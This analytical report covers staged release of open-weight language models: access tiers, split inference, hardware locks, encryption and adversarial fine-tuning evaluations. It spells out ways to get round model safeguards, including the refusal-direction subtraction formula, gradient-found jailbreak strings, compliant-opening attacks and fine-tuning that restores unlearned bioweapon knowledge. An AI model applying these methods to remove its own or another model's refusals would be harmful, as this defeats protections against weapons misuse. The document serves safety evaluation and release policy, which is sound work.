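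### Whether to accept harmful training data

Thinking Machines disagrees with Casper and colleagues about whether a provider should step in before a customer trains a harmful model or only after seeing what happens. Thinking Machines counts guardrails, monitoring and the power to revoke access among the advantages of hosted fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues expect a developer that is rehearsing an open release to leave the training data unrestricted, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Both approaches involve monitoring and leave the provider free to ban a customer afterwards.

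Suppose a customer uploads 500 examples of working malware, each paired with a request for it. A provider that screens uploads will reject the file and learn that somebody wanted a malware assistant, but not how good the assistant would have been or what the customer would have done with it. The provider can find out both by accepting the file, but then the customer has the assistant and will keep all the code the assistant wrote, even after the provider closes the account.

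The provider could instead complete the training but withhold the model until someone had tested it. The test would measure the effect of the data before the customer received anything useful. This approach suits an older kind of service, in which the customer uploads a file and waits for a finished model, better than Tinker, whose customers generate text from the model throughout training. The provider would still not learn from the test what the customer meant to do.

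For the most dangerous subjects, the case for unrestricted data seems weak. A developer can have its own staff measure in private how much malicious training improves a model's knowledge of biological weapons, as some developers have done, without giving the same model to strangers. Real customers are more useful for showing which kinds of misuse people attempt and how, and for lesser harms, such as spam, it may be reasonable to allow some misuse under observation. Casper and colleagues are right that heavy screening would distort what a provider learns about misuse, but a provider can reject a few categories of data outright and still observe nearly everything else.

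The provider also has to be free to use what it observes. Tinker's terms allow Thinking Machines to review customers' data, by machine or by hand, to check compliance and for other "trust and safety purposes", but don't require it to. The company also promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technologies. Counting violations appears compatible with both provisions, but turning a customer's malicious dataset into a permanent test for later models may not be. These terms date from January 2026, before the first Inkling, and business customers may negotiate their own. A developer that wants to use fine-tuning customers' data to inform a release decision should reserve that right in the contract.

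Vetting customers resolves part of the disagreement. Tinker itself has been open to anyone since December 2025, when Thinking Machines ended the waiting list, according to its *Tinker* general availability announcement. For staged releases, however, the company proposes fine-tuning access for vetted defenders, people who build protection against attacks. It cites a team that fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws and won a US government contest for automated cyber defence. Such a team has good reason to train on real malware, and a provider that knows who they are can allow it with much less risk.

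But users chosen for their good intentions will not show the provider what malicious users would do. They can imitate misuse if asked, but the provider would then be running a test rather than observing real misuse. A provider could screen uploads from the general public and let a vetted group work without screening. It would then get some indication of what people want to do from the rejected uploads, and of what is possible from the vetted group's work. It would still have to estimate how well a determined criminal with unrestricted access could achieve the aims seen in the rejected uploads.

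### Letting researchers see inside

Fine-tuning customers can change a model without seeing how it works. Some research requires the model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. None of Tinker's main functions returns activations, and a service labelled "research access" may not provide them either. Thinking Machines' *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* cover proprietary models that the company hosts, and forbid users from fine-tuning the models or obtaining their weights.

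Thinking Machines argues that vetted safety researchers should get deeper access before publication, and cites three discoveries about refusals that researchers made because they could study open weights. First, they used a model's gradients, which show how changes to a prompt would affect the answer, to find odd-looking strings of text that make the model comply. Second, they found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's activations. Researchers can find such a direction by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length one, and *x* is the activation at some point in the model, replacing *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r* removes the part of *x* that lies along *r*. The model then mostly stops refusing. Third, they found that safety training mainly affects the first few words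 of an answer, so a model made to start with a compliant opening will often continue from there.

A developer would want to know this before publishing a model. Ordinary testers might find that the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, while a researcher with access to its activations could show that a single subtraction from them undoes nearly all of those refusals.

Thinking Machines does not specify how vetted researchers would get this access. The developer could, for example, keep the model on its own machines and let researchers connect remotely. They might send requests that return chosen activations, or run their own code in a closed environment from which they can take only approved results. The developer can log what they do and end the session.

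A limit on outgoing data makes the model much harder to steal this way. At one byte per parameter, a 594-billion-parameter model takes up about 594 gigabytes. A researcher taking out one gigabyte a day would need more than a year and a half to copy it, which would give the developer plenty of time to notice. Ten people working together would need only about two months, so the developer should limit the combined total as well as each person's share.

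The same limit also hinders honest research. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), at two bytes per number. The activations for a single token take up about 1.3 megabytes, and those for a 1,000-token document about 1.3 gigabytes, which is more than the daily allowance. Researchers therefore have to analyse the activations on the developer's machines and take away only their conclusions. This works well for planned experiments but badly for open-ended exploration. It also lets the developer see what its critics are looking for before they publish.

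Information can still leak through remote access. An attacker may steal a researcher's password, or hide pieces of the weights in files that look like ordinary results. Findings are harder to contain than files, because a researcher can remember a method for removing refusals or write it down. While the model remains closed, that knowledge may help attackers only a little, since they can't reach the activations. If the developer later publishes the weights, attackers can use the method immediately. It is still better for the developer to learn of the method before release, when it can still change the model or decide not to publish.

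### Gated downloads and the LLaMA leak

The other option is to send approved researchers a copy of the weights. They can then change the model however they like, merge it with others and work without supervision. Their results are also easier to reproduce because, as Solaiman and colleagues note, people who host a model themselves keep the same version, whereas a provider can change a hosted model without notice. But the developer can no longer monitor the research or take the model back.

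Meta tried this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and considered applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the anonymous forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, which transfers pieces of a file directly between users. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but there was no central copy to remove. Within weeks, hobbyists had the smallest version running on laptops. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, much more widely and allowed commercial use.

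Checking an applicant's university address does not prevent a leak, and the risk rises quickly with the number of copies. If each recipient independently has a probability *q* of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 2% for 20 recipients and 63% for 1,000. *q* is unknown and surely varies between people, but a programme large enough to serve a whole research field will be hard to keep secure even if nearly everyone is careful.

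A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's weights or behaviour that can identify an individual copy. Watermarks might discourage an approved researcher from sharing the file, and would help the developer trace a leak if the pattern survived later changes to the model. They would not help the developer recover the weights, and they would deter a thief much less than they would deter the researcher whose name was attached to the copy.

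More recently, developers have tended to keep models under their own control for longer. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3 in the 2026 risk framework, which its developer, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), wrote with Concordia AI. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but the order is sensible because a mistake in choosing the first partners would have been easier to correct than a mistake in choosing who received a copy of the weights.

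The same framework recommends "controlled download for approved users", alongside staged release and structured access for vetted researchers, as ways to keep many benefits of openness without the full risk of public weights. LLaMA's leak is a good reason to treat controlled download separately. A developer can usually limit the damage from an untrustworthy remote researcher by ending their access, but an untrustworthy recipient of a download may make the model public before the developer has decided whether it should be. A developer should therefore send out copies only if it already has enough evidence that a leak would be tolerable, which is nearly the evidence it would need to publish the weights.

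## Splitting, locking or encrypting a model

A developer that is not ready to publish its weights can move some of the computation onto users' machines. It can share only some of the model's layers, lock a copy to particular chips or to a secret key, or provide a copy that stays encrypted even while it runs. Casper and colleagues treat splitting, hardware locking and encryption as possible steps towards open weights, assuming that the developer can monitor use and assess risks at each step. That assumption needs testing, because most of the research on these methods aimed instead to run large models on small devices, hide users' text from the provider, or stop competitors from stealing a model.

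### Dividing a model between two machines

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another of the same length, called the hidden size. A developer can therefore split the stack between two machines, as long as one sends its list to the other where the model is split. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a version in which the user's machine runs the first layers and the server runs the rest, including the final step that scores every possible next token. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) puts both ends of the model on the user's machine and the middle on the server.

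*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system of the second kind for Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. A local graphics card ran the first two and last two layers, along with the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. A rented server ran the other 28. The local part needed only 2 gigabytes of memory. But the same share of a 594-billion-parameter model such as Inkling 2 Small, one-eighth, would take about 74 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, more than most personal computers can hold.

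The developer keeps control because every new token needs the server. It can close an account or withdraw the model, and the layers left on users' machines cannot produce text on their own. The developer can probably also read what people type. To prevent this, Cunningham sent only activations to the server, but a simple decoder trained on about 880 examples still recovered 59% of the tokens when the user's machine ran the first two layers, and 35% when it ran the first eight. A developer would do much better, because it has its own copy of the layers it gave out. Cunningham cites a proof that different texts always produce different activations, and a method that recovers the exact text for anyone who has the weights. A developer could use this to monitor use, although it is a serious weakness in a privacy product.

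The developer loses some of that advantage when users alter their layers, which is also the behaviour it would most like to observe. A user can fine-tune, prune or steer the local part of the model freely. The server then receives unfamiliar activations, and the developer may be able to tell that something has changed without knowing what the user typed. If the final layers stay on the server, the developer can read and filter the answer as the server produces it. The developer could therefore use a split stage to learn how often people tamper with a model when they hold part of it, and roughly what they want from it. It would learn less about what they could do with the whole model, since some changes require access to every layer.

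### The cost of a round trip for every token

Suppose the hidden size is 7,168 and each number takes two bytes (16 bits). The list for one token is then 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes. If the user holds both ends of the model, that much data travels each way for every token. At 20 tokens a second, this comes to about 287 kilobytes a second in each direction, which ordinary broadband can carry.

The delay in exchanging data with the server matters more than the amount of data exchanged. A model normally has to finish each token before it can start on the next. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the server and come back, and the model generates tokens one at a time, the user gets at most 1/0.05 = 20 tokens a second, however fast the chips are.

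Real systems are slower because computing takes time too. Each token took Cunningham's system about 120 milliseconds: 77 on the network, 26 on the local card, 16 on the server and 1 packing the data. The system produced 8.3 tokens a second, compared with about 39 when the local card ran the whole model. With the same hardware and a 50-millisecond round trip, it would produce just under 11 tokens a second.

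More generally, if *a* is the average number of tokens the system produces per exchange, *R* the round-trip time and *C* the computing time per exchange, the speed is *a*/(*R* + *C*). A nearby server lowers *R*. With a 20-millisecond round trip, the ceiling rises to 50 tokens a second, although Cunningham projects only about 16 because of the computing time. The data's route can matter more than the server's distance. One hosting company sent all traffic to its Texas machines through Virginia, which raised the round trip to between 200 and 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second.

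The system can raise *a* by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check them all in one exchange. Cunningham's method, which reuses short sequences from its earlier guesses, averaged 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per exchange. That would raise the 20-token ceiling to about 25. The method reached up to 1.57 on code, but on creative writing so few guesses were right that the extra checking slowed the system slightly. Guesses from a separate small model typically make generation two to three times faster on a single machine. They might help more here, but Cunningham did not test them.

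Compression has a more limited use. *Mobile Edge Intelligence for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes storing the intermediate values less precisely so that the user's machine sends less data. This doesn't shorten the wait for each token, but it does shorten the upload for long prompts. A 1,000-token prompt produces about 14 megabytes at the cut, which takes nearly six seconds to upload at 20 megabits a second.

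The speed limit applies to each conversation separately, so it has little effect on a company that processes thousands of documents overnight and can run many at once. Network delay also matters less as models grow. For a model with 405 billion parameters, Cunningham estimates that the server would take 100 to 200 milliseconds per token, longer than the 80-millisecond round trip. Splitting is slow for a chat product but already usable, and it is the most mature of the three techniques.

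### Rebuilding the missing layers

A split protects the model only until an attacker replaces the missing layers. The attacker could try to reconstruct the originals, or train substitutes that behave similarly, which is a form of distillation. Casper and colleagues conclude from work on small models that attackers can easily reconstruct a small withheld portion. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly report that securing only the output layer, as researchers had earlier done with small models, does not effectively protect large language models.

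Withholding more of a model presumably makes it harder to rebuild, because someone who lacks 28 of 32 layers has to redo far more of the original training than someone who lacks one. But Casper and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand how the effort of rebuilding depends on the model's size, its design or the share withheld. The early work on language models that they review had not compared different places to cut the model or tried a wide range of attacks. Developers therefore have no established figure for how much of a model they need to withhold to keep it safe.

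A substitute does not have to be exact, either. A rebuilt model might write worse essays than the original and still keep most of a dangerous skill. Before choosing where to split the model, a developer should have a skilled team try to rebuild it from several possible cuts, and should test the results for the dangerous skill as well as for general quality. During the split stage, the developer can also look for accounts that collect unusually large amounts of data from the server, although copiers can spread their requests over thousands of accounts, as they did with Claude.

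The developer must decide how many layers to withhold. If it withholds most of them, rebuilding them is probably expensive, but users can alter only a small part of the model and the developer learns little more than it would from hosting. Releasing most of the layers lets the developer see more realistic tampering, but may in effect publish the model. The developer cannot take back layers it has released. If it gives one group the first half of the model and another group the second, the two groups can combine the halves.

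### Locking a model to approved hardware

Hardware locking uses a chain of trust that starts with a key built into a chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks the digital signature on the first piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the program that loads the model. If every check succeeds, the machine receives the key that decrypts the weights and loads them into a protected area that even its owner cannot read. If someone has changed any of this software, the weights stay encrypted.

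In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) describe such checks as common in traditional software. The protected area, called a trusted execution environment, was less common in AI chips. Of the ten chips they compared, only Nvidia's H100 and H200 had one, so they looked for cheaper locks that use differences between ordinary chips.

Their "hard" locks derive a key from a physical property of the chip. One lock counts the clock cycles that a graphics card takes to add numbers repeatedly. Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 gave the same count, so this lock ties a model to a family of cards. The count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, so an attacker could try them all. Another lock uses the pattern in a chip's memory when it powers on, which differs between individual chips and can supply more than 256 bits, too many for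 an attacker to guess. In a test on a small image classifier, the correct key restored the original 95.4% accuracy, while a wrong key reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

"Soft" hardware locks, the weaker kind, make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. Imitating the approved hardware in software made a 2.7-billion-parameter language model run at about half speed, which a determined user would tolerate. Retraining also restored most of the accuracy of some locked image models within about five passes through the data.

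Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own. They designed the locks to stop someone who has stolen a model but lacks the approved hardware, and they exclude attackers with physical access to that hardware. In a staged release, every approved user has that access, so a developer would need the full chain of trust and the protected area, and would have to rely on the chip's manufacturer to have built both well.

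Small chip revisions, ageing parts and driver updates can change a machine's fingerprint and lock out a legitimate user. A developer can allow some variation in the fingerprint, but the lock may then admit more machines. The developer also has to support whatever hardware its users own. Casper and colleagues point out that specialised secure chips may cost too much for smaller organisations.

A simpler option is to encrypt the file and control the key. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format in which a remote service checks that the developer's conditions are met before it issues a key. The developer could see who opens the model and when, and could refuse further keys. But the format lets users decrypt the weights with ordinary Python software. Without protected hardware, someone who controls the machine can then copy the weights from memory, so a user approved even once may be able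 to leak them.

A developer could learn from a hardware lock who wants to run the model locally, on how many machines and perhaps for how long. The developer would learn what these users do with the model only if the protected software also kept a log. The developer would also learn almost nothing about tampering, because a working lock prevents it.

### Public weights with a secret key

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a lock that needs no special chip. They trained language models that behave differently when their weights are rearranged using a secret key. The key lists which components swap places, such as attention heads (parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another) in different layers, and affects about 5% of the weights. Rearranging an ordinary model would ruin it, so they trained both arrangements from the beginning.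 They then taught extra skills only to the rearranged version and penalised changes to the public version's behaviour.

In one test, the researchers taught the rearranged version 400 invented biographies. It recalled all of them, while the public version recalled none. They then simulated an attacker who had half the biographies and fine-tuned the public version on them. The public version learned that half but still recalled nothing from the other half. Guessing part of the key did not help much either, since applying a random 85% of the swaps was almost as useless as applying 5%.

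The models had only 180 million and 650 million parameters, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security. They tried three kinds of attack, and one partly identified which weights the key moves, though not where they go. In the test with the biographies, the attacker taught the public version the facts they already had about as quickly as they could have taught an ordinary model. The lock therefore hides what the developer put in, but it does not prevent users from adding a similar skill with their own data.

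In a staged release, a developer could publish all the weights and hold back only the key. It could also release several keys in turn, since El Feghali and colleagues built a version with three levels of access. But while the key was withheld, the release would provide evidence only about the public version, because nobody without the key would be using the restricted skills. A leak of the key would also be permanent, because the developer could not change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded. The key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up less than 300 kilobytes, small enough to attach to an email.

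### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that it cannot read. As a toy example, suppose that encrypting a number means multiplying it by a secret number, 7, so 3 and 5 become 21 and 35. Someone who does not know the secret can add those to get 56, and the owner of the secret can divide that by 7 to get 8, the sum of 3 and 5. Real schemes are far harder to break, and the fully homomorphic ones also allow multiplication.

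Language models also use operations other than addition and multiplication, such as division and exponentials, so programmers replace these with polynomials that give nearly the same results. An encrypted value can go through only a limited number of operations before noise builds up and could corrupt the answer. A slow procedure called bootstrapping then has to refresh the value. Running a model on encrypted data therefore takes a great deal of computation.

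Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014) proposed an early method for running neural networks on encrypted data in *Crypto-Nets*, so that people could use somebody else's model without revealing their data. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that existing systems could handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion, is roughly ten thousand times too large.

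Newer systems have passed that limit by running Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides code for a complete version. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work automatically between several graphics cards. Both papers report how long the model takes to process a prompt, while *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) focuses on generating new tokens.

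| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Process a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Process a 128-token prompt | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Process a 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 22 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Generate one token | Graphics card | Just under 100 seconds |

This is fast progress, but at 100 seconds a token, a 500-token answer takes nearly 14 hours. Cunningham's local card ran an unencrypted model of similar size roughly 4,000 times faster, at about 39 tokens a second.

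These systems are also unsuited to a staged release because they encrypt the user's prompt, with a key the user holds, and leave the weights readable on the server. Fan and colleagues state that they do not try to protect the weights. A developer that wants to hand out its model needs the weights to stay encrypted on the user's machine while it keeps the key. *Efficient Pruning for Machine Learning Under Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) describes a similar setup, in which the owner encrypts a model before uploading it to a cloud server, and the server can read only the model's structure.

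Encrypting the weights makes every step slower. *Fully Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning as a Service* (2021) puts the slowdown at about a factor of ten. Multiplying the figure from Yu and colleagues by ten gives about 17 minutes a token for an eight-billion-parameter model. If the time also grew in proportion to size, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 14 hours a token. This is a crude extrapolation, but even with a thousandfold speedup the model would need 50 seconds a token.

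Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer publishes the encrypted model and keeps the exclusive ability to encrypt inputs for it. The developer would presumably also have to decrypt the outputs, which for an ordinary chat model means decrypting every token. It could then read everything, as it can with a hosted model, and could cut off access at any time. But users could hardly tamper with weights they cannot read, so the developer would learn almost nothing that it could not learn more cheaply by hosting the model.

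The encryption would also have to remain secure over time. In the Llama systems, its security depends on the assumption that a mathematical problem called ring learning with errors is hard to solve. Someone who keeps the encrypted file can wait for a better method of solving it, and the developer cannot re-encrypt their copy.

### Whether these are stages at all

An extra stage is worth adding if it provides evidence unavailable from hosting the model and the developer can still stop the release. Encrypted weights do not provide such evidence. Hardware locks are more promising, because they could reach people whom a hosted stage misses. Huang and colleagues argue that some users need a model on their own premises to keep their data private, and these users may well be among the first to download open weights. But they would accept a locked copy only if the developer could not read their data.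 The developer would therefore learn that these users exist, and perhaps how much they use the model, but very little about what they do with it.

Privacy techniques also tend to remove the oversight that a staged release depends on. *FuseFSS* (2026) speeds up a method for running a model across two servers without revealing the prompt to either. The paper acknowledges that such methods may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention, and suggests access controls, rate limits and output checks instead. A developer could adopt these, but it would lose the record of blocked and refused requests that makes a hosted model's logs useful.

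Of splitting, locking and encrypting, only splitting lets users change a working model that the developer can still switch off. But a developer that mainly wants to know what tampering can achieve would learn more by giving vetted researchers access to all the layers on the developer's own machines. The researchers would not have to rebuild missing layers, and the network would not delay each token. Splitting makes sense mainly for learning what a wider public tries to do, and only after the developer has measured how hard the missing layers are to replace.

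None of the experiments described here tested whether an intermediate release predicted what happened after a full one. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking and homomorphic encryption to be useful only in niche applications. Locks may be more valuable as a permanent alternative to full publication than as a stage before it. A hospital could keep a locked model on its own machines for years, and a developer could publish a model while keeping the key to its most dangerous skills indefinitely.

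## Testing a model as if its weights were already public

While a developer still holds the only copy of a model's weights, its staff can alter them as strangers would after publication and measure what the altered model can do. They don't have to wait to see what users try, and no filter or missing layer limits what they can change. The results are the most direct evidence a developer can get about unsupervised use before it begins, but they depend on how hard the testers try.

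### Three tests of the same model

A developer can use three kinds of test to measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. In a product test, testers question the service as customers use it, with every filter running. In a guardrail-free test, they send the same questions straight to the model without the filters, though the model may still refuse to answer. In an adversarial fine-tuning test, they first train the model to stop refusing, and perhaps to get better at the dangerous task, then ask the same questions.

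| Test | What the testers change | What a reassuring result may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Product test | Nothing | Abilities that the filters or refusals block |
| Guardrail-free test | They switch off the service-side safeguards | Abilities that refusals suppress or that more training would add |
| Adversarial fine-tuning test | They also retrain the weights | Abilities that a better attacker would bring out |

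Worst-case capability is the highest score that anyone could get from the weights within some budget, by any prompt or alteration. Apart from luck in the scoring, it must be at least as high as any score the testers obtain, so product tests and guardrail-free tests give lower bounds. They can prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't do more. Trying more prompts doesn't solve this, because there are far too many to cover. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

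Fine-tuning usually raises the lower bound a good deal. But nobody can try every training method either, so Tse and colleagues overstate the result when they write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract. The result could also overestimate harm, because the testers may have better data and engineers than any real attacker, and a model that answers exam questions well may be of little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. An adversarial fine-tuning test therefore gives an estimate, and anyone using it needs to consider whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

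### What prompts fail to find

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much testing with prompts alone misses. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, to Llama 3 8B. They saved several versions during the process and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked each model with five methods of searching for effective prompts and six kinds of tampering, and scored the results on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

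The original model scored 70%. One unlearning method cut this to 24%, no better than guessing. The best prompts raised the score to 38%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 71%, so the model had kept the knowledge. With another method, the model scored 26% before any attack, 28% with the best prompts and 66% after tampering. Testing with prompts alone would have been even more misleading here, because an evaluator would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about the subject. Fine-tuning recovered the knowledge in no more than 16 training steps.

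Che and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could be used to estimate the success of prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. The better of their two main fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose details most of the team could not see, on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a good cautious estimate even for a model that will stay hosted, but the exceptions confirm that prompt attacks can sometimes do better. Every model in the study came from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the margins could be quite different for a larger one.

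### The gap grows with the model

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in one sense, safety training keeps pace as models improve. The paper compares Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their refusals.

The researchers estimated how dangerous a model was by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP, a benchmark of mostly harmless questions, by the share of openly dangerous requests it agreed to answer. They called the product "effective dangerous capability", and the difference between its values for the model with safeguards and the model with them removed the "safety gap". Ideally they would have asked real weapons questions and checked the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

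On biology, accuracy rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to around 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. Most models with their refusals intact answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while models without them answered up to 95%. Multiplying accuracy by the share of dangerous requests answered, the largest model would score at most about 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05) with its refusals and 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95) without them. The smallest model would also score below 0.05 with refusals, but only about 0.52 without.

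Someone who tested only the guarded versions would therefore see almost no change as the models grew, and would miss that the weights were becoming more capable. This is a particular problem for a developer that releases one size at a time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and uses each size to judge the next.

The measure probably understates how steep the rise is, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. An accuracy of 55% then means knowing 40% of the answers, and 85% means knowing 80%. Knowledge would double from the smallest model to the largest, while accuracy rises by only about half.

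The product is still a rough proxy. A model that answers harmless microbiology questions well may do worse on questions about weapons, and if so, the figures for models with their safeguards removed are too high. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, whose safeguards were not designed to resist tampering. Even before it was altered, one Llama model with 70 billion parameters complied much more readily than the others, so size was not the only influence.

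The method testers use to remove refusals can also affect the results. Fine-tuning made most of the Llama models 10 to 30 percentage points worse at answering harmless trivia questions, although the larger models lost less. Removing the refusal direction from the weights, a version of the subtraction described earlier, left the quality of their answers about the same. A tester who uses only a crude method may damage the model and mistake the damage for a lack of ability.

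Hardware limits what outsiders can test. With eight H100 chips, Dombrowski and colleagues could not run their standard removal methods on the 405-billion-parameter model. They had to write separate code to fine-tune a compressed version, and could not try the gentler method on it. Many of today's leading open-weight models are larger, so their developers may be among the few organisations able to run the full test on the models where it matters most.

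### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker is a group with technical expertise, good training software, a way to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods on a near-final version of the 120-billion-parameter model.

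The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on difficult science questions. They then trained it to be more dangerous in biology, using a web browser and expert material, and in cybersecurity, using a computer terminal and 264 exercises from hacking competitions. They held back the professional-level exercises for the final test.

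The biology training made a large difference on some tests, including a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. The safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer, and a product test would have recorded only that score. The fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. But it still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data specifically for that skill.

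OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model whose refusals it had also removed for the biology tests. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

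The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and a little extra training on hacking did not fix them.

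An attacker can also try again after a failure. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*a*), where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. If *a* is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller *a* means the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each retry helps less. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but they would probably expose an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

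Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance it. They fine-tuned only their own model and tested the other open-weight models largely as released. This probably exaggerated the danger of gpt-oss relative to the others, which makes it safer to conclude that gpt-oss was not a substantial advance.

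Other weaknesses may have led the study to understate the risk. The training data was fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools around the model were basic. Nobody tried extended further training on biology texts, including those OpenAI had earlier filtered out. A patient attacker could improve on all of this. The comparison with o3 also offers limited reassurance, because by then OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted product, as High in biology. A model that roughly equals o3 on some tests may not be far below that level.

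Still, the study gave OpenAI evidence that it could not have obtained by hosting the model, and the company says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. OpenAI described the training only in outline and did not release the altered models. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also noted that such tests had no standard procedure, and that most research on tampering had covered fine-tuning, with much less on merging, pruning and other changes.

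A later example is Thinking Machines' testing of Inkling, which it published in July 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company first ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge, for misuse of models that can operate tools, and for harmful content in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations then got early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. They found nothing that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models.

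Thinking Machines also ran its variants that comply with harmful requests through its tests on weapons and hacking. The variants offered no help beyond what comparable open-weight models already provide. This corresponds to the first half of OpenAI's study, in which testers removed the model's refusals. Thinking Machines does not describe training the models to be better at biology or hacking, and it published its conclusions without scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the comparison was. The company's case was also easier to make because other developers had already published models at least as strong. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

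### Kimi K3 and a date fixed in advance

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack. CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment on 23 July.

The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a description of a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, with credit for partial progress. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.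 CAISI left the average ExploitBench score of the strongest US models out of its text, but Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives it as 76.2%. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking as of June, but far worse than the US models:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
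| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

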